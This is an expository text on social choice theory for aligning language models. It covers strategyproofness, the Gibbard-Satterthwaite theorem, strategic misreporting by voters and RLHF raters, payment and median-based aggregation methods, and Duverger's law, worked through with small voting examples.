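It is safer to set the fixed limits first, by a different rule, and to share out only what remains. But it is hard to decide what counts as a limit. If a bare majority can add one, the 60 can declare that direct answers to medical questions are a matter of safety, and the 40 get a share only of the decisions the majority is willing to give up. Consensus selection prevents this, but if the organisers count the two would-be bomb-makers as a group, those two could block a limit that everyone else supports.

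A more ordinary complaint is that random answers are unpredictable. A doctor who recommends the chatbot can't tell patients what it will say, and a tester who sees ten referrals in a row can't be sure of an eleventh. Taking turns is much less open to this complaint, because the developer can assign turns by topic. If the chatbot always refers users who ask about doses and answers everything else directly, the 40 get the 30 decisions they care about and the same question always gets the same treatment. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work. On highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but they note that apparently neutral answers can carry a hidden slant.

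Separate models would give each group its preferred answer on all 100 questions. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer can form the groups in advance, for instance by country, or after seeing people's feedback, and that a badly served group might pool its resources and build its own system. A single product can do something similar with an ensemble of policies, using the one that fits a user's stated preferences. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that tailoring answers to each user may narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already believe.

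Separate models work best when people care only about the answers they get themselves. If the 40 want referrals for their own questions, giving them a cautious model solves their problem. But it helps them very little if they think no chatbot should give anyone a dose, because they want to influence the model that the other 60 use.

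## When voters and raters gain by misreporting

Most of the counts so far assumed honest ballots, but the nine citizens with the ranking BCA have a reason to misreport theirs. The Borda count elects C, their second choice, with 25 points to B's 24. Each of them who moves C to last place, a tactic voting theorists call burying, takes a point from C and gives it to A.

| BCA citizens who bury C | A | B | C | Winner |
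|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 24 | B and C tie |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 22 | B |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 21 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 20 | A |

If two or three of the nine BCA citizens bury C, their favourite, B, wins, but if five or more do, the winner is A, which all nine rank last. If two BCA citizens bury C and the two CBA citizens retaliate by burying B, A wins with 24 points to C's 23 and B's 22, although all four rank A last.

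A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever their true preferences and whatever ballots the others cast. The table shows that Borda fails this test. The first citizen to bury C changes the winner if the organisers break ties in favour of B, and the second does if they break ties in favour of C. The other three rules from the first count of these ballots also fail, and two citizens are enough to change the result under each.

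| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | Two CAB citizens vote for A, because C is well behind | A |
| Instant runoff | A | Two BCA citizens put C first | C |
| Borda | C | Two BCA citizens put C last | B |
| Ranked pairs | B | Both CBA citizens put B last | C |

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no better rule would solve the problem. Their theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

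- The rule returns exactly one winner for every profile and makes no use of chance.
- At least three options can win, each under some profile.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- No voter can ever gain by misreporting.

Every rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite of the possible winners. Gibbard's version covers ballots of any kind, so it applies even to grades, which fall outside Arrow's framework.

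The full proof is long, but the 23 ballots are enough to prove a narrower claim, that no strategyproof rule always elects an option that a majority ranks first. Suppose x wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving any option from below x to above it. Under a strategyproof rule, x must still win. Suppose some other option y won instead. If the old ballot ranked y above x, a voter whose true preferences matched the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranked y below x, then the new one does too, and a voter whose true preferences matched the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one.

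If such a rule elects B on the 23 ballots, it must still elect B after the citizens, one at a time, move C to the bottom of their ballots, because nothing rises above B. But 12 of the 23 citizens now rank A first. If the rule instead elects A on the original ballots, moving B to the bottom gives C 15 first places. If it elects C, moving A to the bottom gives B 13. Whichever draft the rule elects, it ends up rejecting a majority's favourite. The theorem is stronger than this result because it requires no assumption about majorities.

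Each way around the theorem gives up one of its premises. Dropping the requirement of three possible winners, voters' freedom to hold any ranking, or the ban on using chance to pick the winner leads to a different kind of rule. Payments change an assumption that the list leaves unstated, which is that voters care only about which option wins.

### Two options, or preferences along a line

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it. But a series of two-way votes can be manipulated. Suppose the citizens first choose between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B by 12 to 11 and then loses to C. But if one of the four ABC citizens votes for B in the first round, B beats A by 12 to 11 and then beats C by 13 to 10, so that citizen gets their second choice instead of their last. RLHF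 has the same weakness. A rater sees only two responses at a time, but all the comparisons feed into one reward model, so an answer about one pair can affect the ranking of another.

Another way to prevent strategic misreporting is to restrict the preferences voters can have. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three raters whose honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6. Each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5, and the first rater can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whatever the first rater reports, because the other two scores are both 6. In general, a rater can move the median only by reporting a score on the opposite side of it from their honest score, which moves the median further from the result they want.

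The same reasoning applies to draft constitutions if they lie on a single scale and every citizen prefers drafts nearer to their own position. With the earlier profile, which ran from permissive to cautious, the organisers would order the 23 citizens by their favourite draft and adopt the twelfth citizen's choice, the moderate draft B. The original 23 ballots don't fit any such scale.

Taking medians also stops being strategyproof once the developer uses them to choose between responses. Suppose three raters honestly grade response X at 8, 6 and 5 and response Y at 7, 4 and 9, in the same order, and the response with the higher median wins. Y wins by 7 to 6. The first rater prefers X and can make it win by lowering Y's grade to 0, which cuts Y's median to 4. This works because the rater's honest grade for Y was the median; lowering a grade that was already below the median would not have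 changed it.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A rule that uses chance is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting. Random dictatorship, which draws one citizen at random and adopts their favourite, is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then gets that citizen their favourite. On the 23 ballots, A is chosen with probability 8/23, B with 9/23 and C with 6/23.

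Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules if voters may rank three or more options in any order and an option that everybody ranks first is certain to win. A random dictatorship draws one voter and selects that voter's top option. Some voters may be more likely to be drawn than others, but the odds can't depend on the ballots.

Maximal lotteries are therefore open to manipulation, and voters can sometimes help their favourite by ranking it lower. On the 23 ballots, the lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. If one BCA citizen claims to prefer C to B, B's lead over C falls from three votes to one, and the probabilities become 1/9, 7/9 and 1/9. The chance of the citizen's favourite, B, rises from 64% to 78%, and the chance of their last choice, A, falls from 27% to 11%.

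Random dictatorship removes any gain from misreporting, but it ignores everything on a ballot below first place. In the permissive-to-cautious profile, the moderate draft beats both rivals head to head but has only a 6/23 chance of winning. A draft that one citizen ranks first and the other 22 consider dangerous has a 1/23 chance. These seem serious drawbacks to accept for honest ballots when the choice will govern a model's behaviour for everyone.

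### Payments and later checks

A payment rule can make honest reporting worthwhile by charging people for their effect on everyone else. Suppose three clinics share a chatbot. One values direct answers at $10,000, and the other two value referrals at $4,000 and $3,000. Each clinic reports an amount, the chatbot follows the side with the higher total, and any clinic that changes the outcome pays what the change costs the others. The first clinic gets direct answers and pays $7,000, the combined value of referrals to the other two.

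The clinic could not reduce this payment by exaggerating, and if it reported less than $7,000, it would lose an outcome worth $3,000 more to it than the payment. If the other two valued referrals at $12,000 in total, the first clinic could still win by overstating its value, but it would pay $12,000 for something worth $10,000. Economists call such schemes VCG mechanisms, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

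Several research groups have adapted payment schemes to language models, including Haoran Sun and colleagues for fine-tuning with several reward models and Ermis Soumalias and colleagues for advertising. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, object that most of these schemes cover a single round of feedback, and that settling a payment with every user for every query is expensive. A more basic objection to using VCG for a vote on values is that it measures preferences in money, so a rich citizen who cares a little can outbid a poor one who cares a great deal.

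Hao and Duan reward accurate workers with influence instead of money. In their model, workers report how likely they think each of two responses is to be right, for instance on whether a particular road is congested. The platform averages the reports, giving every worker the same weight at first, and trains the language model on the result. Later it learns the truth, perhaps from the nearly 40,000 sensors that California's transport department has built into its roads, and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then the workers' best strategy.

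They also prove that the total loss, compared with always relying on the most accurate worker, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform used the median report instead, the total loss could grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because a median never gives the most accurate worker full weight. The method works for traffic because sensor readings can eventually be used to check who was right, but no such check exists for whether a chatbot should have refused to write a satire, so the method can't reward honesty about values.

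### Proportional lists give reasons to hide support

Proportional rules give voters a different reason to misreport. In the earlier example with 60 citizens on one side and 40 on the other, all 100 supported a ban on helping with bomb-making. Proportional approval voting chose the ban, three majority principles and one minority principle, a list that scored 185 points. The ban with two principles from each side scored 183.3.

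Now suppose 11 of the 40 leave the ban unmarked, although they support it. The rule counts them as having won less, so their other marks carry more weight. The first list falls to 179.5 points and the second to 179.7, so the minority gets its second principle and keeps the ban. As with burying, this can backfire if too many people try it. If all 40 do it, the ban looks like any other principle that only the majority supports, and lists that leave it out score as well as lists that include it.

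Dominik Peters proved in 2018 that no rule for choosing a committee from approval ballots satisfies both a weak form of proportionality and a weak form of strategyproofness, so switching to another proportional rule can't avoid this kind of problem. Choosing the five principles with the most marks is strategyproof if every citizen wants as many of their approved principles as possible on the list, since leaving out an honest mark can't help. But that rule gives the 60 all five places. A developer who wants to protect the minority has to accept that some citizens will have a reason to hide what they support.

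### One strategic rater among many

In RLHF, a rater can bury a response, or rank it lower than they really do, by misreporting a single comparison. Under ideal conditions the rewards follow the Borda count, so if two raters who prefer B to C and C to A claim to prefer A to C, response B can get the highest reward instead of C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for RLHF and noted that it gives raters a reason to misreport.

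More elaborate training methods have the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that learn separate rewards from raters who disagree. One maximises the total reward, and the other the reward of the worst-off rater. As in linear social choice, raters value a response by a weighted sum of its features, and a strategic rater answers comparisons as if using different weights.

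Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response a has 0.5 units of each feature, and response b has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters answer honestly, a wins by 1 to 0.75, and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method picks b and the first rater gets 0.75.

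The damage can be much greater than this. Suppose ten raters each give detail a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives warmth a weight of 1. Response a has 0.99 units of detail. Response b has 0.1 units of warmth and 0.995 units of length, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, a wins by 0.99 to 0.1. But if the eleventh rater pretends to care only about length, b's reported total rises to 0.995 and the method picks b. The raters' true total then falls by about 90%, from 0.99 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues bring that total as close to zero as they like by reducing b's warmth further.

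This example works only if one rater can claim a preference as strong as the other ten raters' combined. The developer could prevent that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but this would also erase honest differences in how much people care. Nor would it stop the first rater in the smaller example, whose lie would still make b win by 0.53 to 0.5.

### Why a strategyproof method can lose so much

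Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one immune to such lies) may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare, even with unlimited data. For a panel of 23, that is about 4%.

The proof uses a training method as a voting rule. Each response has its own feature, so raters can value the responses in any way. Each rater's ranking becomes a set of values, with 1 for the favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice and almost 0 for everything else. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either always follow the same rater or choose only between the same two responses.

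Both possibilities can lead to a response with far less total value than the best one. Suppose the method always follows one rater, who ranks x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. The method picks x, which has a total value of about 1, although y has a total value of almost k. If the method can choose between only two responses, all the raters may want a different one, and the total value is then close to 0.

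Using a random rule does not improve the bound. Suppose 23 raters each have a different favourite but the same second choice, which each values almost as much. Random dictatorship always picks one rater's favourite, worth a total of about 1 across all raters, and never picks the shared second choice, worth almost 23.

The proof works only if raters' tastes can vary as freely as the rankings in the voting theorem. In practice, a few features may account for most of what people like about a response, which may allow less extreme trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction on tastes to construct their method.

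### Taking the median of each weight

Their method, the pessimistic median, estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error. For each feature, it then finds the range of medians possible within those margins. It picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those possible medians.

The method is strategyproof under perfect information if the developer can set each feature independently of the others, meaning that the average feature values that policies can achieve form a box. The best policy then takes as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. This amounts to a separate two-outcome majority vote on each feature, so no rater gains by lying. With real data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so the guarantee becomes approximate. The bound on a rater's gain is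 inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. Those comparisons have to cover the whole range of policies that a lie might produce, while guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually need data only about the best policy.

A developer probably cannot set features independently. A chatbot that refuses more requests is usually less helpful, and an answer of fixed length has less room for warmth if it includes more detail. If features trade off, raters can gain by lying under the median. This can happen with responses a and b from the two-rater example when three raters have the following weights.

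| Rater | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a beats b by 0.50 to 0.45. The first rater prefers b (0.75 to 0.70) and can make b win by claiming not to care about warmth. The median weight on warmth then drops to 0.1, which lowers a's score to 0.35.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an upper limit on the welfare the method loses when raters are honest. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of raters grows, but another part grows unless each rater supplies more data. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each rater.

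The argument for the shrinking part relies on the median weight approaching the average weight in a large group. It does if opinion is symmetrical. But if 60 citizens slightly prefer direct medical answers, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 strongly prefer referrals, with a weight of −1, the median favours direct answers while the average favours referrals. Adding more citizens in the same proportions changes neither result. The method is hard to manipulate partly because it doesn't count how strongly people feel, which is sometimes what matters most.

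### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines what a developer can do with the weights people report, leaving aside how to estimate preferences. In its model, a deployed system answers a stream of queries by choosing between two responses to each. The system's impact is a list of how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than it would by tossing a coin. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature.

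A rule is strategyproof exactly when each participant has a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what the others report, and the rule gives each participant their favourite item from their own menu. Under such a rule, no one can improve their menu by lying, and an honest report gets the best item on it. Conversely, if a rule is strategyproof, a participant's menu is the set of results they could bring about with different reports. Under random dictatorship among 23 citizens, for example, each citizen controls 1/23 of the impact and can choose any possible behaviour for that part. This condition is not very practical, because nobody has found an explicit list of all the rules that meet it, even for lotteries over a few options.

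The paper therefore turns to a simpler family of methods, in which participants vote on every query. The vote may be a majority decision or a random draw, as long as extra support for a response never makes it less likely. A participant's welfare is a sum over queries, and on each query, voting for the response they prefer is always a best choice. Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes that people may hold any preferences over outcomes. It doesn't rule these methods out, because here everyone's welfare must add up across queries in the same way. The argument would fail for a user who wanted consistent answers and didn't much care which kind.

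Pooled RLHF belongs to this family if raters always choose the response they prefer, the queries in training and use have the same distribution, and the system picks each response as often as its reward model predicts that raters would. Suppose users face each of the three pairs of drafts equally often. Under the ideal fit, the system then chooses A, B and C in the proportions 20, 24 and 25. A BCA citizen who buries C changes these to 21, 24 and 24, so the system chooses their last choice more often, their second choice less often, and B no more often than before. Burying helps the citizen only when the developer trains the model to favour the highest-scoring response, as in the Borda example and as developers normally do.

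Raters can also gain influence by exaggerating weak preferences. Someone who slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it in 60% of comparisons, but could choose it every time instead. This is mildly dishonest, since the rater does prefer that response, but it hides how strong the preference is, and the distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues rely on that information.

### The measured cost of random dictatorship

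The paper proves that a single model can give every citizen the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, without a separate model for each citizen. If 60 of 100 citizens want direct answers to a question, a model that answers directly 60% of the time does as well for each of the 100 as drawing a citizen at random and following that citizen's preference. When the target requires complete certainty on some queries, for instance because all citizens agree, the single model can only approximate this result. The developer has to fix each citizen's share of influence before collecting reports.

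In principle, the welfare loss has no limit. In the example with 60 mild and 40 strong preferences, random dictatorship does worse than tossing a coin because it usually follows the people who care less. To test this on real preferences, the researchers estimated individual weights from four sets of human choices and calculated how much of the best possible welfare a random dictatorship would lose, measuring welfare as the gain over a model that chooses at random. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query.

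| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot response is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger when people are more evenly divided. Suppose 60 people want one response, 40 want the other, and they all care equally. Following the majority every time satisfies 20 more people than it disappoints. Random dictatorship gives the minority its way 40% of the time, which reduces the average difference to four.

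The chatbot figure is the most relevant one here. It comes from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, each of whom had made at least 20 comparisons, with the responses summarized by 15 features. A loss of a quarter is far from the worst case, but it isn't small. It is also specific to random dictatorship. The experiments did not include a majority vote on each query, which is strategyproof under the same assumptions and loses nothing when everyone cares equally. They also treated people's recorded choices as honest, so they measure the loss from preventing manipulation, not how much manipulation there was.

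### Do raters misreport?

Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor the impact-space paper documents a rater who lied to change a model's values, though both treat it as a possibility. The examples that Hao and Duan cite come from other settings. Weather forecasters are known to overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. But forecasters may just expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have falsely claimed to own certain devices or have certain experience to qualify for better-paid work. This shows that some online workers lie for money, but not that raters lie to change a chatbot's values.

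Strategic answers would be hard to find in the data. A rater who ranks A above C may be burying C or may sincerely dislike it, and the comparison looks the same either way. Checking for inconsistency would not catch a careful manipulator, whose answers would be consistent, and the inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues identified might have been careless or unsure.

Contractors probably have much less incentive to misreport than voters do. A contractor who labels a few hundred out of a million comparisons can hardly change the reward model, and may never use the chatbot it is used to train. Twenty-three citizens choosing a constitution have more at stake, and two of them can change the result. But citizens who want to misreport need to know roughly how the others will vote, because burying C helps the BCA citizens only if neither too few nor too many of them do it.

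Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less reason to manipulate a vote if they don't know the other voters' preferences or which rule will apply. They add that organisers often can't guarantee such ignorance, just as a secret design can't guarantee that a computer is secure. Hiding the rule would also keep outsiders from checking the result. Organisers can publish the rule in advance but withhold running totals until voting closes. This makes a successful lie harder to plan, though it doesn't make the rule strategyproof.

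## Why plurality voting leaves two viable options

Under plurality, voters need very little information to misreport successfully. In the earlier example, two citizens with the ranking CAB voted for A and changed the winner from B to A. They only needed to know that C was running third, which they could have learned from a single poll. The other supporters of C can read the same poll, and if they all act on it, C ends up with no votes.

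An option is viable if voters believe it has enough chance of winning to be worth voting for. Even a good, popular option may not be viable. Draft C wins the Borda count, and 15 of the 23 citizens prefer it to A, but it has the fewest first-place rankings, so a citizen who hears the standings may well think a vote for C is wasted. The moderate draft in the permissive-to-cautious profile has the same problem, although it would beat both rivals head to head. Viability depends on how voters expect each other to vote, so it can change even if nobody changes their opinion of the drafts.

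### Duverger's law

In the early 1950s, the French political scientist Maurice Duverger connected wasted votes to the number of parties. *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (Bouton and Ogden, 2017) quotes his law that "the simple-majority single-ballot system", meaning plurality, "favors the two-party systems". He gave two reasons. The mechanical effect is that small parties win a smaller share of seats than of votes. A party with a fifth of the votes in every district may win no seats. The psychological effect is that voters notice this. *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law* (Palfrey, 1989) quotes Duverger as writing that electors soon realise "their votes are wasted if they continue to give them to the third party", and so move to the less bad of the two leading parties.

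In one of Duverger's examples, 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 radical voters choose one representative. If two moderate candidates split the moderate vote evenly, each gets 50,000 votes and the radical wins with 80,000. Moderate voters therefore have a reason to vote for whichever moderate candidate looks stronger.

Duverger described a tendency that works through parties and voters over many elections, and he did not claim that every third party would disappear. The mechanical effect concerns seats in a legislature, so it does not arise when 23 citizens choose one constitution. Only the psychological effect can reduce the number of viable drafts in a single vote.

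### Comparing the chances of a tie

A ballot is pivotal if it changes the outcome, which under plurality means that it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Suppose a CAB citizen values C at 1, A at v and B at 0. Compared with voting for A, voting for C gains 1 − v if the ballot decides between C and A, and gains 1 if it makes C win instead of B. Voting for A gains v if it makes A win instead of B. The citizen should therefore desert C if

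v × P(AB) > (1 − v) × P(AC) + P(BC),

where P(AB) is the chance of deciding between A and B, and likewise for the other pairs. This is Palfrey's condition in slightly different notation. A voter's opinion of C appears on only one side of it, and the chances of a tie usually matter far more than the value of v.

Suppose everyone else votes independently, choosing B with probability 9/23, A with probability 8/23 and C with probability 6/23.

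| Number of citizens | Chance of A and B tying for first, compared with B and C |
|---|---|
| 23 | 2.5 times as high |
| 230 | About 50 times as high |
| 2,300 | More than a trillion times as high |

C can tie for first only if it does much better than expected and neither A nor B finishes ahead of it, which hardly ever happens in a large electorate. With 230 citizens, someone who ranks C first, A second and B last is better off voting for A than for C as long as A is worth more than about 4% as much to them as C is.

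Palfrey turned this reasoning into a theorem about large electorates. He assumed that voters know how preferences are distributed but not how any other individual will vote, and that nobody votes for their last choice. Suppose C keeps some fixed share of the vote, smaller than A's and B's, as the electorate grows. Ties involving C then become negligibly rare compared with ties between A and B, so practically every supporter of C does better by voting for A or B. C's share must therefore shrink to zero, which contradicts the supposition that it stays fixed. The same argument works for any number of candidates and always leaves two.

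The theorem does not determine which two options remain viable. Palfrey notes that any pair of candidates can be the viable pair, and on the 23 ballots each pair has a different winner.

| Drafts that citizens believe are viable | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 to 11 | A |
| B and C | 13 to 10 | B |
| A and C | 8 to 15 | C |

In each row, the citizens' belief is correct because the draft they dismiss gets no votes. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) call this a voting equilibrium, in which voters act on their preferences and their perceptions of which candidates are in contention, and the result confirms those perceptions. Strategic voting can therefore elect any of the three drafts, depending on what citizens first believe about the race.

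Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, doubt that real voters compare the probabilities of ties, because people are bad at estimating probabilities. They also show why a theory needs some uncertainty. If all 23 citizens voted for A, even those who rank A last would have nothing to gain by switching, because no single citizen could change the result. Almost any set of ballots is stable in this sense.

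Under a simpler alternative, a voter looks at a poll and considers all results reasonably close to it. The voter rules out voting for a candidate if, across those results, voting for another would never lead to a worse outcome and would sometimes lead to a better one. Suppose a poll of 100 voters shows 45 for a, 40 for b and 15 for c. A supporter of c who prefers b to a would vote for b, because b might catch a and c almost certainly won't. In simulations, voters who followed this rule also tended to concentrate on two candidates.

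### When second and third place are level

The political scientist Gary Cox drew attention to an exception. Suppose one of the citizens who rank A first had ranked C first instead, so that a poll showed B with nine votes and A and C with seven each. People who want to stop B can't tell whether to abandon A or C, because a tie between A and B is about as likely as a tie between C and B. If nobody switches, A and C stay level and voters still have no way to tell which to abandon. Political scientists call this a non-Duvergerian equilibrium. In a Duvergerian equilibrium, at most two options get votes.

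Palfrey considers such cases rare because they require an exact balance, though he thinks India came close to one. The Congress party dominated there, and its rivals were too evenly matched for voters to pick one as the main opposition. He also allows for a three-way tie, in which everyone votes for their favourite.

Fey (1997), in *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law*, argues that the exception, an even split between B's two rivals A and C, is unstable as well as rare. Any variation in beliefs leads voters away from it. If a few people think A is slightly ahead of C, some of C's supporters will move to A, and a new poll will show a real gap that persuades others to follow. This argument depends on voters having time and information. In a single vote without polls, the even split could survive and let B win, even if most voters prefer either rival to B.

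### One poll of 23 citizens

Palfrey's theorem describes what happens as an electorate grows without limit, but the table of ties shows that 23 voters are too few to rely on it. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) prove a result for electorates of fixed size. In their model, everyone votes honestly in a poll, then all voters revise their ballots at the same time. Each voter expects the others to vote as they did in the poll, except that each has a tiny chance of switching, and picks the ballot that is best as that chance shrinks towards zero. In effect, the most likely way for a ballot to matter is the one that needs the fewest switches by other voters.

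The poll of the 23 citizens gives B nine votes, A eight and C six. A CAB citizen sees nine votes for B, eight for A and five for C among the others, so a ballot for A would force a tie with B even if nobody switched. A CBA citizen sees the same numbers. If one other voter switched from B to A, A would lead nine to eight, and a ballot for B would force a tie. A ballot for C can't matter unless at least two others switch. The four CAB citizens therefore vote for A and the two CBA citizens vote for B, while everyone else keeps their original vote.

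| | B | A | C | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2.92 |
| After one revision | 11 | 12 | 0 | 2.00 |

The effective number of options is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. It equals three when three options have equal vote shares and falls towards one as votes concentrate on a single option. It depends only on how people voted, so votes for an option that everyone considers hopeless still raise it.

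Weigel and colleagues prove that nobody then wants to move again. With three options and an honest first poll, this holds if the runner-up leads the last option by at least two votes, as A does here. A one-vote lead is enough if the gap between the top two is even. With more options, the result holds if both leaders are at least four votes ahead of all the others. If voters' preferences are random draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the leaders fall short of this four-vote margin shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

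The revision changes the winner from B to A, which also wins under instant runoff. But A is the last choice of the nine BCA citizens. If those nine and the six original supporters of C all voted for C, C would win 15 to 8. No single citizen can start this shift, because a BCA citizen who switches to C without the others only takes a vote from B.

### Polls that never settle

When the runner-up is only just ahead of the last option, voters can overreact. In one example by Weigel and colleagues, four voters start with A, three with B and two with C. B's three supporters like A almost as much, and they move to A because C is so close behind B. At the same time, both of C's supporters move to B, their second choice. A now has seven votes, B has two and C has none. Since C has no votes left, the three who left B return, and B wins by five to four.

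That example settles after two revisions, but others never do. Suppose two voters always choose A, a third ranks B first and C second, and a fourth ranks C first and B second. The third and fourth voters each see that they could force a tie with A by switching to the other's favourite. Both switch, so they swap ballots after every poll, and A stays ahead with two votes to one each for B and C.

In a cycle with six voters, the totals themselves keep changing. Two voters rank the options ACB, two rank them BCA, one CAB and one CBA, and each of the first four likes C nearly as much as their favourite. The poll starts with two votes for each option. The supporters of A and B all move to C, while one supporter of C moves to A and the other to B, which leaves one vote for A, one for B and four for C. C's supporters then return, giving C all six votes. Finally, the supporters of A and B go back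 to their favourites, which restores the three-way tie.

Larger electorates can have longer cycles. Weigel and colleagues construct a cycle with 27 voters in which the totals repeat every five rounds and the individual ballots every ten. C leads throughout that cycle, but in another example, with six voters, A and B alternate in first place. If organisers ran repeated polls in a race like that, the winner would depend on when they closed the vote.

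All these cycles require a near-tie and voters who revise their votes at the same time. Weigel and colleagues leave open whether cycles also occur when voters revise one at a time. Their results suggest that one clear poll can coordinate voters, while a series of polls in a close three-way race may keep them changing their votes.

### What the argument assumes

The prediction of two viable options depends on four premises:

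- There is one winner. With several winners, more options can stay viable, as Cox's M+1 rule describes.
- Each voter has one vote. A supporter of C has to desert C to help A only because the ballot doesn't allow support for both.
- Voters know roughly how the options stand. If supporters of C think it is second, they have no reason to leave.
- Voters care about the result and act on it. Someone who votes to express an opinion, or who thinks A and B are equally bad, gains nothing by switching.

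*Strategic voting under conditions of uncertainty* uses an agent-based simulation to test the premise about voters' knowledge. When the model accounts for what voters know about the parties' chances, more than two parties can emerge under plurality, contrary to Duverger's law. Without polls or past results, people may disagree about which option is hopeless, and a voter who abandons their favourite risks switching to the wrong alternative.

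Voters may also care about the result in a different way than Palfrey assumed. Bouton and Ogden point out that a single ballot in a large election has almost no chance of deciding the result, so voters who cared only about changing it would rarely vote. They instead study "ethical" voters, who follow the rule that would be best for their group if every member followed it. In their main model, a majority prefers both A and B to C but disagrees about whether A or B is better.

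Then either everyone votes for their favourite (sincere voting) or the whole majority votes for the same option. No conditions allow both outcomes. Sincere voting is more likely when each half of the majority strongly prefers its own favourite, when C would be only slightly worse than the majority's second choice, when C has less support, and when the majority is evenly divided. In Palfrey's model, the strength of preferences stops mattering as the electorate grows. Bouton and Ogden cite evidence that it influences real voters, which is a reason to expect more third options to survive than Palfrey's theorem implies.

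### Evidence from the laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from experiments, where researchers can set people's preferences. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) recreated the problem of Duverger's moderates. They paid participants according to who won and told everyone how many voters had each set of preferences. A majority was split between two similar candidates, and a minority larger than either half of the majority favoured a third. The third candidate would lose a two-way race against either of the others but would win the three-way race if everyone voted for their favourite.

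Polls before the vote significantly reduced how often that candidate won. The winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot, although the order told voters nothing about the candidates' merits. In a series of identical elections, past results also helped the majority coordinate, and when there were polls, its two candidates often took turns winning. This fits the theory's claim that preferences alone don't determine which two options survive. It also suggests that organisers can influence a vote on draft constitutions by choosing which draft to list first.

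Forsythe and colleagues also compared voting rules in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996). Under plurality, two candidates predominated. By the end of a series of elections, most votes in each group were consistent with a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium differed between groups. The candidate who would lose to both rivals head to head still won occasionally, even with polls, so coordination sometimes failed. The participants had unusually good conditions for strategic voting, because they knew one another's preferences and had money at stake.

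### How many voters desert their favourite?

Studies of real elections measure strategic voting in two ways. Some compare people's votes with their stated preferences, and in the research Bouton and Ogden summarise, between 3% and 17% voted for someone other than their favourite. Others estimate that between 40% and 85% of voters are strategic, which includes people whose best strategy is to vote for their favourite. In the example with 23 citizens, everyone is strategic, but only the six supporters of C, or 26%, desert their favourite. The other 17 already support one of the leaders, so they have no reason to switch.

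A low desertion rate is therefore compatible with widespread strategic voting. Viability depends on how many supporters of trailing options desert them, which a percentage of all voters doesn't show. Some researchers doubt that strategic voting explains Duverger's law. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* argues that strategic behaviour by candidates is enough to explain it, even if voters are honest. To the extent this is right, two-party politics under plurality is weak evidence about a vote on draft constitutions, since drafts, unlike candidates, can't choose their positions or decide whether to run.

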